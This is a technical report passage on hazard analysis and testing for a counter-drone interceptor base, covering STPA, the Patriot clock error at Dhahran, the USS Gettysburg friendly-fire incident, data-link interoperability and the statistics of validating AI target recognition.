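Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw. In the rescue-helicopter example, it would show an abort order going down to the interceptor but no confirmation coming back to the operator.

The team then checks the commands for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous because a controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry must include the circumstances that make the action unsafe, as in "the operator authorises an engagement while the track is a rescue helicopter", because authorising an engagement is otherwise normal work. The team keeps the entry even if a safeguard already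 exists, because the safeguard may fail.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. A common cause is a false picture of the situation. For example, the interceptor's image model may label a helicopter as a drone, and the steering software, working correctly, then guides the interceptor to the helicopter. The team also looks for correct commands that have no effect, such as the abort that the interceptor discarded. Thomas (2024) presents a newer way to generate these causal scenarios that leaves the earlier steps of the analysis unchanged.

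### The US missile-defence assessment

The best published precedent for a site like the example base is a much larger system, the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the US Missile Defense Agency assessed it using a method based on STPA. The system combined sensors on ships, early-warning radars, command software and ground-based interceptors. Separate programmes had developed many of these components, and some were upgrades of equipment already in service. Each had its own safety work, but connecting them created new risks.

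The agency assessed two versions of the system, Limited Defensive Operations and Block 04. The analysts joined late in development, when the design was difficult to change, and had to work largely from existing documents. For each command sent between two parts of the system, they recorded on a worksheet how it might be missing, wrong, mistimed or cut short. They then examined the requirements, design and test records to see whether each of these problems could occur in the system as built.

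To illustrate the method, Pereira and colleagues use a fictional interceptor system and the hazard of an unintended launch. In it, a command called "fire enable" allows the launch station to accept launch orders. They find two ways in which the station could receive it by mistake:

- **Old tracks.** The fire-control software sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and at least one track is active. Operators choose the rules for marking tracks inactive. If they switch off all the rules, every old track stays active, and an accidental "weapons free" enables the launch station with no threat in the sky.
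- **Test commands.** Crews regularly test the system with a simulator in place of the interceptor. When someone connects a live interceptor, a short time passes before the fire-control software receives notice of the change. A command meant for the test could reach the live launch station during that gap.

All the components worked as intended in both cases. The second case could easily happen at an air base that trains its operators on live equipment.

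Pereira and colleagues report that the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for accepting risks and helped them plan fixes. This is good evidence that engineers can apply STPA to a large mixture of old and new weapons, but weaker evidence that STPA beats other methods. One author was the system's safety officer and the other two worked for a safety-engineering firm, and the paper has no count of the hazards they found or comparison with another method on the same system. It also predates today's learned AI.

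### Authorise and abort at the example base

The worksheet for the example base assumes approval mode. After the operator authorises an engagement, the order takes up to 3 s to arrive, the launch takes 8 s and the flight takes 12.5 s. The operator must therefore authorise the engagement at least 23.5 s before the drone reaches the 1 km line.

| | Authorise engagement | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An attacking drone is approaching and the operator gives no order. The attack gets through. | The interceptor is heading for a rescue helicopter and the operator does not call it off. |
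| Given wrongly | The operator authorises an engagement against a light aircraft with a broken transponder. | The operator calls off an interceptor that is chasing a real attacker. |
| Given too late | The drone is less than 23.5 s from the 1 km line. Debris falls on the base, or the interceptor never catches the drone. | The interceptor is so close to the helicopter that it cannot turn away in time. |
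| Stopped too soon | The authorisation expires while the launcher is still powering up, and nothing launches. | The command system stops sending the abort before the interceptor has turned away. The next target update steers it back towards the helicopter. |

Filling in the table lowers the earlier estimate of how long the operator has to abort. That estimate was at most 9.5 s after launch, but an order sent then could arrive just as the interceptor hits. If the interceptor needs 2 s to turn clear, the operator has at most 7.5 s.

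Pereira and colleagues concluded that "stopped too soon" makes no sense for "fire enable", because it is a single command with no duration. But the base's authorisation remains valid for a time, so it could also last too long. If the launcher doesn't start and the operator moves on to another track, the interceptor might launch minutes later on the stored authorisation.

Each entry can have several causes. The operator might fail to authorise an engagement because air traffic control is slow to answer, or because two operators each assume that the other is dealing with the track. Or the operator might authorise it promptly, but the interceptor might discard the order as stale. The mismatch that lost the abort can therefore also lose a launch order and let an attack through.

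A wrong authorisation, like those that led US Patriot batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003, can have equally ordinary causes. At the example base, the connection to the flight-plan computer might be down, leaving a field on the operator's screen empty. The operator could read this as "no flight plan" when it means "not checked".

### Why holding fire counts as a hazard

In the missile-defence example, the analysts set aside the case where the "fire enable" command is missing, because a missing command cannot cause the unintended launch they were studying. They noted that it might be a concern for the mission instead. This scope is reasonable for a study of one hazard. But if the example base's whole analysis had the same scope, a launcher that never fires would rate as the safest.

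Leveson and Thomas allow the loss of a defence mission to count as a loss, so the base's table lists a missing authorisation as well as a wrong one. The team therefore has to analyse extra safeguards in the same way. For example, a rule that the operator must always phone air traffic control would use 15 s of the 17 s available against a 250 km/h drone. The rule would help to protect civil aircraft but make an attack more likely to succeed, and the team would have to record both effects.

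It is less clear whether MIL-STD-882E (2012) covers this loss, because it defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, and an attacker causes these on purpose. The base can still include failed interceptions in its own hazard log.

STPA lets the people responsible rank the two losses, and the ranking may need to change with the situation. Holding fire on a doubtful track is probably right when airliners are on approach and there is no warning of an attack. It may be wrong during an attack, after the airport has stopped all flights. The commander and the airport should agree on the ranking for each situation beforehand, since an operator with 12 s cannot work it out.

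### Turning entries into requirements

To turn an unsafe control action into a requirement, engineers reverse it and add numbers that a test can check. Three entries from the example base's table become:

1. **Authorise, not given.** For drones flying at up to 250 km/h, the operator's screen must show the track, the camera image and the result of the flight-plan check within 22 s of detection. This leaves the operator at least 12 s to decide. Testers can replay approaches from every direction while the network is busy, and the slowest run must pass.
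2. **Authorise, given wrongly.** If a correct IFF reply arrives after the operator authorises an engagement but before the interceptor leaves, the command system must cancel the launch within 1 s and alert the operator. Testers can use an inert interceptor and send a reply at each second of the 8 s launch sequence.
3. **Abort, stopped too soon.** The interceptor must begin to turn away within 3 s of the operator pressing abort, and must not resume the attack without a new authorisation. Testers can keep sending target updates after the abort, and repeat the test with a link that drops halfway through.

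STPA shows where a limit is needed but not what it should be, so engineers set the limits using the time budget and their own judgement. Neither manufacturer could demonstrate the third requirement alone, because the test needs the command system, the network and the interceptor together. That test would have exposed the original mismatch the first time an abort took more than two seconds to arrive.

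### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

Two older methods are still in wide use. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as "the interceptor does not obey an abort", and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects.

For the lost abort, an FMEA would probably include a dead radio and a crashed computer, but would be unlikely to include an interceptor that correctly discards an old message, because nothing failed. A fault tree could include it, but only if the analyst had already thought of it. Pereira and colleagues criticise fault trees in general for giving no help in choosing the events, so that the result depends on the analyst's experience and insight. They argue that engineers using STPA know what to ask about each command, and know they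 have finished once they have examined every command.

Leveson and Thomas go further, reporting that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, though, and for details they point readers to presentations at STPA workshops. A longer list of causes also isn't necessarily better if most of the additions are trivial.

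STPA also has gaps. If the team leaves a neighbouring unit out of the control structure, it will never examine that unit's commands, however carefully it completes the worksheets. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how fire spreads, so the example base would need a separate analysis of where debris can fall.

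The older methods are better at some things. A fault tree can show that two supposedly independent safeguards share a power supply, and an FMEA works well for finding out what happens if a relay in the launcher sticks closed. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex recommends fault trees, accepts FMEA only alongside another technique, and tells engineers to consider STPA for software and control systems. The same division of work would be sensible for the example base.

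### Working without probabilities

A common objection to STPA is that it yields no probabilities. It cannot show a base commander whether a wrong engagement is likely once in ten years or once in a thousand. The airport's operator may also want to know this before agreeing to have interceptors nearby.

Leveson and Thomas reply that probability applies only to things that vary randomly, and that software and human behaviour don't. The software at the example base will discard an abort that is 2.5 s old every time. How often that happens depends on how busy the network is when someone presses abort, and nobody can calculate that from the software's past reliability. MIL-STD-882E had already based its software index on control instead of probability for a similar reason.

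Estimates of human error exist, but they are often too broad to be useful. Suppose the operators at the example base assess 200 doubtful tracks a year. With the test centre's range of 0.001 to 0.1, they would make between one mistake every five years and 20 a year. An engineer could put any figure in that range into a fault tree and get an answer that looks precise.

Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

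This is a good argument against inventing numbers, but engineers should still use the test data they have on how often radios drop out and relays stick. The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, also requires a probability level for each hazard, although engineers may choose it from a description when they have no data. Leveson has described the approach behind STPA as compliant with the standard, but a base would still have to add those levels itself. In their MIT master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) object that traditional risk assessment concentrates on component failures and neglects the hazards that exist before anything fails.

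STPA's lack of probabilities is a bigger problem when the team has to decide what to fix first. Every scenario in STPA traces back to a loss, so the team can put those that could kill people at the top. But at an air base most of the serious scenarios could kill someone, so a stuck relay and a misleading empty field on a screen would rank equally. The team has to use other criteria, such as how many things must go wrong together and how much work each fix takes. Changing the empty field to read "not checked" would take a programmer very little time, so it makes sense to do that first.

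## Connecting the interceptor to the shared air picture

A single setting, the age at which the interceptor discards an order, caused the lost abort at the example base. Linking the interceptor to the air picture adds many more settings that must match. Each track reaches the interceptor as a message with fields for its number, position, speed, time and identity, and the software at both ends must interpret every field the same way.

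### Eight things that must agree

| What must agree | How disagreement arises | What an operator or test log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Track numbers | Two systems number their tracks separately, or one reuses the number of a track it has dropped | One object under two numbers, or a track that jumps hundreds of metres in a second |
| Coordinates | One system gives height above sea level and the other height above the ground, or one uses true north and the other magnetic north | A steady error in height, or bearings that are all wrong by the same angle |
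| Sensor alignment | A crew replaces or knocks a radar or camera, which then points slightly to one side | Two tracks side by side for one aircraft, further apart at long range |
| Clocks | A clock drifts, or one system records when the echo arrived and the other when it sent the message | Position errors along the line of flight that grow with the target's speed |
| Identity labels | One system has more labels than the other, so the translation merges some | A label that changes as it crosses the link, without any new evidence |
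| Message meanings | Two teams use one word for different events | "Engaged" on the screen, but no launch in the launcher's log |
| Weapon status | The launcher reports only changes, and one report gets lost | A launcher that shows as ready after the crew has unloaded it |
| Operating mode | One end restarts and returns to its default setting | A launch with no matching authorisation in the log |

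Errors in coordinates and alignment are usually the easiest to find because they are steady. A radar misaligned by one degree misplaces a drone 5 km away by 87 m. Where magnetic north differs from true north by three degrees, confusing the two misplaces the same drone by 262 m. Engineers can find both errors by flying a test drone that records its own position and comparing that record with the radar's track.

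Reusing track numbers causes trouble only occasionally, so a short test may miss the problem. Suppose the command system loses an attacking drone, track 27, behind a hangar and later gives its number to a light aircraft. An interceptor still chasing track 27 would turn towards the light aircraft. The command system should therefore wait a long time before reusing a number, and the interceptor should reject any update that implies the target moved impossibly fast.

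The main question in translating identity labels is how to treat "unknown". The old command system might have six labels between friend and hostile, while the interceptor's software has only "target" and "protected". Whoever writes the translation has to assign unknown aircraft to one of these two. If they choose "target", doubt about an aircraft's identity will never stop the interceptor from pursuing it.

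A message can mislead even when both systems interpret it correctly. Suppose a camera's software reports with 80% confidence that an object is a drone, and the radar's software copies that result into its own report. If the command system starts from even odds and treats the two reports as independent, it will calculate a confidence of 94%. The log will show two sources in agreement even though both figures come from the same image.

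If a launcher reports only changes in its status, the command system can't distinguish "nothing has changed" from "the link is down". Repeating the full status every second solves this, provided the screen shows "unknown" as soon as the reports stop. Operating mode needs a stricter rule, and the launcher should not fire unless both ends report the same mode. Otherwise, if the interceptor system restarts in veto mode while the operator's screen still shows approval mode, the operator may wait for a request that never comes while the system fires.

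### How an old track leads to the wrong aircraft

Suppose a friendly fighter is chasing a drone towards the example base, 250 m behind it, with both flying at 150 m/s. The interceptor receives a track of the drone that is 2 s old, and the drone has flown 300 m in that time. The reported position is therefore 300 m behind the drone but only 50 m behind the fighter. If the interceptor's software picks the aircraft nearest to the reported position, it picks the fighter.

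The fighter becomes the nearer of the two once the error exceeds 125 m, half the distance between them. At 150 m/s, a delay of 0.83 s causes an error that large. If both aircraft were flying at 50 m/s, a 2 s delay would cause an error of 100 m, and the software would still pick the drone. Tests against slow drones could therefore miss a delay that would make the software pick the fighter at higher speeds.

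The usual remedy is to record when the radar measured each position, so that the interceptor can calculate where the target should be now. This works well in steady flight but less well in a turn. A drone turning at about twice the acceleration of gravity would be some 40 m from its predicted position after 2 s. The calculation also depends on the radar's and interceptor's clocks agreeing. If the interceptor's clock is 2 s slow, a 2 s old track looks new and the software doesn't correct it. If the clock is 2 s fast, the software moves a fresh track 300 m too far forward.

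Small errors can also add up. Suppose the example base's engineers allow an uncorrected delay of 0.5 s, worth 75 m, and a radar alignment error of one degree, worth 87 m at 5 km. Each is below 125 m, but if the drone flies across the radar's field of view, both errors can lie along its path and total 162 m, enough for the interceptor to select the fighter. The engineers should therefore set one limit for the total error and divide it among the teams, as they do with the time budget.

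### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not engage it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer converted into seconds. One-tenth has no exact value in binary, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each tick introduced an error of about 0.000000095 s.

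In 100 hours, the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 mph (1,676 m/s), so it would travel 575 m in that time. However, the audit's table lists a shift of 687 m, which implies a speed of about 2,000 m/s. By either figure, the missile was far outside the range gate. The table below adds the equivalent error for the example base's faster drone.

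| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift for a Scud, from GAO | Shift for a 150 m/s drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 0.5 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 4 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 10 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 51 m |

The Patriot's designers expected it to move often, run for only a few hours in one place, and face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. In the Gulf, batteries stayed put and ran for days against much faster targets. An existing error in the computer became dangerous only under these conditions.

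On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which GAO calculates would take about 20 hours. The officials never did that calculation, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

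The Patriot had no built-in recorder. The Israeli data came from external recorders, which US commanders had chosen not to use because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The example base should test beforehand that its recorder does not disturb the equipment, and record every track, message and clock reading from the first day.

The base also runs its equipment for months at a time. At the Patriot's rate of drift, the clock error would reach 0.83 s after about ten days, enough for the system to confuse the drone with the fighter. Modern computers keep time far more precisely and can correct their clocks from satellite signals, but that correction can stop without anyone noticing. It would be sensible to require the command system to compare its clock with the interceptor's every minute and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.1 s. Engineers should also run the complete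 system for several weeks before accepting it. The Army carried out such an endurance test on the Patriot after the war.

### Recognising the base's own interceptors

The example base's interceptor flies at 80 m/s (288 km/h), which is faster than an early Shahed. The base's radar detects it as a small, fast aircraft near the runway. The radar needs 7 s to form a reliable track, so the interceptor appears on the screen about 5.5 s before it reaches the target, just as the operator is running out of time to abort. If the command system raises an alarm for any fast track without an IFF reply, the operator may get a second alarm at that moment. A neighbouring unit's radar may show only an unidentified drone coming towards it.

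An abort makes this worse because the interceptor flies straight towards the base, as an attacker would. A DroneHunter that has caught its target returns more slowly, but with a hostile drone hanging underneath it.

An IFF transponder would let older radars and neighbouring units identify the interceptor as friendly, since they can already query one. However, it adds weight and cost, and the owners may be reluctant to put secret military codes in an aircraft that could crash in a field. The interceptor could instead report its position over the data link, and the command system could match each report to a radar track and label the track friendly. This costs less, but it works only while the link is working, and neighbouring units need to receive the reports too.

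The simplest option is to label anything that appears near the launcher just after a launch as friendly. This is risky unless the label expires quickly, because an attacking drone could appear in the same area.

The label can also end up on the wrong aircraft when the interceptor reaches its target. At close range, both may appear on radar as one echo. If the interceptor misses, the echo splits again and the tracking software may swap their labels. The drone would then be able to fly on towards the base labelled as a friend, while the command system would propose engaging the interceptor. Testers can check for this by repeatedly flying an inert interceptor close past a target drone and counting how often the labels swap. After any close pass, the command system should mark both tracks as doubtful until it has new evidence of which is which.

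### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile shot down a jet, and the other narrowly missed. The crew used conventional missiles and Aegis, the Navy's long-established combat system, rather than AI interceptors. The case is still relevant because faults in IFF and data links contributed to the crew firing on friendly aircraft.

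The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes it at length, the cruiser led air defence for the carrier's strike group but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut planned group training from ten days to two. The Gettysburg did not help plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return.

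Link 16, a military radio network that carries aircraft positions and identities, was one of two systems that should have shown that the jets were friendly. Its performance on the cruiser had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network was down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but the investigation still lists a problem with its position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

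The other was IFF, which failed intermittently and in several ways. Sailors had seen old replies remain on the display and encrypted military replies fail to appear. Some replies did not match the tracks that the ship shared with other units, and some tracks moved in spirals. A test log at a fixed site might show very similar clock, track and identity errors. Nobody reported the faults properly up the chain of command, and the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was failing.

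That night the Houthis, the Yemeni group under attack, responded with drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than the crew expected. As the jets returned, the cruiser was changing its watch and had to reduce its radar coverage to land its helicopter. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had a fault. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

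The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also reports that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes another finding, that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

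The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor training, backup and cohesion but leaves out the equipment. This seems too narrow, because a senior officer told reporters the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and another said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue". The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which can be right only if "mechanical" excludes faults in software and electronics.

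Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an unofficial account before the investigation came out. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that position reports, encrypted IFF replies and electronic-warfare messages sometimes got stuck in the ship's command software. He says one operator had identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. Eyer also says the ship automatically sends an IFF query before firing and blocks the shot if a valid reply comes back.

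If he is right, that safeguard stopped working as soon as replies went missing, because the system treated no reply as permission to continue. The example base's requirement to cancel a launch after a correct IFF reply has the same weakness. The base could install a transponder at a known position and query it every minute. If the transponder failed to answer, the screen would change from "no reply" to "IFF not working" for every track, and the system would lock into approval mode. This would catch a broken receiver or a blocked message queue at the base, but not a broken transponder on an approaching aircraft.

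Some of the other lessons also carry over to fixed sites:

- Known faults should stay on the operator's screen until someone fixes them, so that a new shift doesn't have to rely on being told.
- If a radar loses a friendly aircraft for a while and then finds it again, the new track should carry a note that a friendly aircraft was recently there.
- The base's operators need to know when friendly aircraft will return and by what route, even if another unit planned the flight.
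- A fault at one site may exist wherever the same software runs, so someone has to pass the news on.

The lesson about training together applies less directly to a fixed base because, unlike a ship that joins and leaves a group, it has the same neighbours every day and can practise with them often. But the base has less time than the cruiser's crew to notice a mistake, and many of the civil aircraft nearby cannot send an encrypted military reply.

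### One command system or a shared standard

Linking six products directly to one another would take up to 15 connections, each with its own translation of times, labels and meanings, while linking each product to a central system takes six. The central system can be one common product, such as Lattice in the United States, or the base can keep separate products that all use a shared message standard.

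The UK Ministry of Defence developed SAPIENT, the best-known standard for counter-drone equipment. In SAPIENT, sensors and weapons are "edge nodes" that exchange messages with a "fusion node", which combines the reports and can assign tasks. The ministry's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, explains that the standard defines what information the parts exchange but not how they work internally. This lets companies keep their designs secret and buyers replace one company's camera with another's.

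*NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* (Savage, 2023) reported that SAPIENT had connected sensors to 12 command applications at an exercise, and that NATO planned to make it a formal standardisation agreement. NATO has since adopted it as a recommendation, which is weaker than an agreement, but according to Defence Online (2026), compliance is becoming a de facto requirement for suppliers. A UK government case study, *Security breach averted*, credits SAPIENT-compliant equipment with helping Dutch forces intercept unauthorised drones during the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025.

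In May 2026, NATO's communications agency, NCIA, ran an interoperability exercise in the Netherlands with more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command applications. NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) says that the exercise included interceptors. One company received a certificate for connecting its command system to 31 fusion nodes and 15 edge nodes, according to its press release, *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (Autonomy Global, 2026).

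That certificate covers connectivity, and the free test software for SAPIENT checks only whether a component's messages comply with the standard. NCIA also assessed track stability, identification and the whole engagement chain, which are closer to what a base needs to know. The agency then took the best performers to an exercise with troops in Latvia in August. Captain Joe Pisoni, who directs the series that includes the exercise, described technical interoperability as "only the starting point" (NCIA, 2026).

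SAPIENT also encourages sensors to analyse their own data and send only a short summary, such as a track and a classification, which saves a lot of bandwidth. However, if a camera sends "drone, 80%" without the image, neither the operator nor the command system can check the result. The ministry warns that AI in sensors can produce false alarms and inconsistencies, and recommends comparing several sensors. For engagements, the example base should also require the camera to send the image.

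A common command system reduces the scope for disagreement because one team chooses the clock, labels and track numbers. The ministry promotes SAPIENT partly to avoid dependence on one supplier, but even it accepts that a single supplier can have advantages in performance and assurance. Each interceptor still needs a translation between its own software and the common system, which is where the example base lost its abort order. A fault in the common system can also affect every site that uses it, as the IFF problem in Aegis affected other ships. At a base with separate systems, someone who compares the air pictures may notice that they differ.

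For a single base with a small engineering team, a common command system is probably easier to make safe. A shared standard is more useful to an owner who expects to replace interceptors every few years as drones get faster. An owner can have both by buying a common system that accepts standard messages. Either way, the base needs a short document that defines all eight items in the table, and one engineer with the authority to reject a product that doesn't follow it.

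### The US inspector general's evaluation

The Pentagon's inspector general is now examining how well American counter-drone equipment works together. The project was announced on 20 April 2026 as a check on whether the military services were following the policies of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that chose Lattice. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026), issued on 8 June, changed the aim to finding gaps in interoperability and the corrective actions needed to standardise it. It also extended the work from the Pentagon to other military sites and to manufacturers' premises, where evaluators could compare how each company interprets a message.

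DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a January advisory on protecting military bases in the United States, is separate from the office's later interoperability evaluation. The U.S. Department of War said that the advisory found "unclear and inconsistent policies", and that the inspector general closed its first recommendation on 24 February. Closing that recommendation doesn't settle whether the equipment works together. The interoperability evaluation appears to have produced no published findings by early December 2026, so a base choosing an interceptor now will have to look for mismatches itself.

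## Testing the AI that recognises and follows the target

Near the target, a learned model in the interceptor chooses which object in view to follow. If the model chooses the wrong one, an accurate air picture is little help, so engineers have to measure how often that happens.

### Four questions for the camera

A claim that software "recognises drones with 98% accuracy" could refer to any of several tasks. At the example base, four questions about an object each need their own test.

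| Question | What a camera contributes | What the test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | A shape that stands out from the background | Empty sky, cloud edges, lights on the ground |
| Is it a drone? | Outline and movement | Birds, debris, helicopters, light aircraft |
| Is it the assigned target? | Continuity from one frame to the next | A second drone or a friendly aircraft close by |
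| Is it hostile? | The type of drone, sometimes its load | Images can't settle this |

The second question gets harder to answer with distance. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view covers about half a metre per pixel at 1 km, so a drone with a 2.5 m wingspan appears about five pixels wide. A gull with half that wingspan appears just as wide at 500 m. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of detection methods, lists birds and airborne debris as frequent causes of confusion because their outlines and flight paths resemble those of drones. Ordinary cameras perform even worse at night and in haze or glare.

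To answer the third question, the software can follow one object from frame to frame and compare its direction with the position the ground radar reports. This works well while only one object is in view, but it is much harder when a fighter is chasing the drone or when two drones of the same type fly side by side.

Whether a drone is hostile depends on who is flying it and why, and an image seldom shows either. The police and an attacker may buy the same quadcopter, and a box carried under it could hold a camera, medicine or explosives. In wartime, a Shahed-shaped aircraft approaching from enemy territory is very probably an attacker, but much of that confidence comes from its route and the fact that there is a war. The base should therefore ask for separate results on the first three questions and refuse any software that labels a target "hostile" from its image alone.

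### Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Suppose the example base's software examines 1,000 tracks, one of which is an attacking drone. The software flags 99% of attacking drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average:

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) = 9%

The software is right about 99% of the tracks, yet ten of every eleven alarms are false. A maker's test could easily hide this. In a test with 500 images of attack drones and 500 of other objects, the same software would raise 495 real alarms and 5 false ones, so the maker could truthfully advertise that 99% of its alarms were real.

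A second check of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. It confirms 99% of the real alarms, leaving 0.98, and 1% of the false ones, leaving 0.10. About 91% of the remaining alarms are then real. But the base then misses about 2% of attackers instead of 1%.

Both results depend on how common attackers are. During a raid in which 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, 92% of alarms are real after a single check. At a quiet site where one track in a million is hostile, only about 1% of alarms are real even after two independent checks. An operator who learned to trust the software during a raid would therefore trust it far too much once attackers were rare again.

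### Why two models may make the same mistake

The 91% figure assumes that the second check repeats only 1% of the first check's false alarms. The table shows how the figure changes if the second check repeats more of them but still confirms 99% of the real alarms.

| False alarms that the second check repeats | False alarms left per 1,000 tracks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 | 91% |
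| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
| 100% | 10 | 9% |

Two models that learned from similar images are likely to be some way down this table. If few of those images show a gull against a low sun, neither model has had much chance to learn to tell one from a target. Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee different training images, because good collections are scarce and many developers use the same public ones. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of an experimental interceptor, trained its detector on four existing collections totalling 184,400 images, all of which other developers can use too.

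Some scenes are also difficult for models of quite different design. *UAV-DETR* (2026), which introduces a new drone detector, compares it with several others on the same pictures. In one scene, an older detector missed both drones and raised several false alarms, while another older one missed one drone and raised one false alarm. Both struggled again when the background was a tree canopy, but three newer designs found the drone there, so the choice of model makes some difference. However, the pictures illustrate the new detector's strengths and are too few to show how often two models fail together.

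The base's engineers can measure this directly by running both models on, for example, 10,000 images of harmless objects. If each model wrongly flags 1% of the images and their mistakes are independent, only about one image should fool both. If 50 images fool both, the second model is repeating half of the first one's 100 mistakes.

A check that uses evidence other than images is usually better than a second image model. A transponder reply or a call to air traffic control doesn't depend on the light. Radar isn't affected by glare either, but a radar that classifies objects by their movement may still confuse a bird with a drone.

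### How many trials are enough

Suppose the interceptor's software picks the right object in every one of *n* test flights. If the true chance of failure in each flight is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is approximately:

Upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ number of trials

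This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. The last column of the table assumes the base can run 20 test flights a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported | Days of flying |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 |

If the base has 200 doubtful tracks a year, a failure rate of 1% could still mean two mistakes a year. Reducing that to one mistake in 50 years requires a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take over four years of daily flying to demonstrate. If the system fails once during testing, supporting a rate of 1% takes about 474 trials instead of 300. If the engineers retrain the model to fix that failure, they should restart the count because they are testing a new model.

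The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 frames in ten seconds, but because those frames show the same drone against the same sky, they are much closer to one trial than to 300.

The trials must also represent the conditions in which the base will use the software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that test evidence supports a claim about a system in service only as far as the test conditions match real operations. For example, three hundred flights on clear afternoons support a rate of 1% only in those conditions.

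Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. One published list for a road-sign detector has three or four levels each of rain, fog, glare, general light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take more than half a million trials. Engineers have to choose the combinations that matter most and rely on other safeguards, such as a run-time monitor, for failures too rare to measure.

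### What simulation can add

Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable. It also allows tests that would be too dangerous to fly, such as sending an interceptor towards an airliner to see whether the software recognises the airliner.

Simulation can also fill gaps in the images. *SimD3* (2026) describes a synthetic collection in which birds flap, glide and bank at different distances from drones, some of which carry payloads. The paper reports that no earlier public synthetic collection combined labelled birds with other, unlabelled bird-like objects. Before paying for test flights, engineers could use such images to check whether a model confuses a distant flock with a group of drones.

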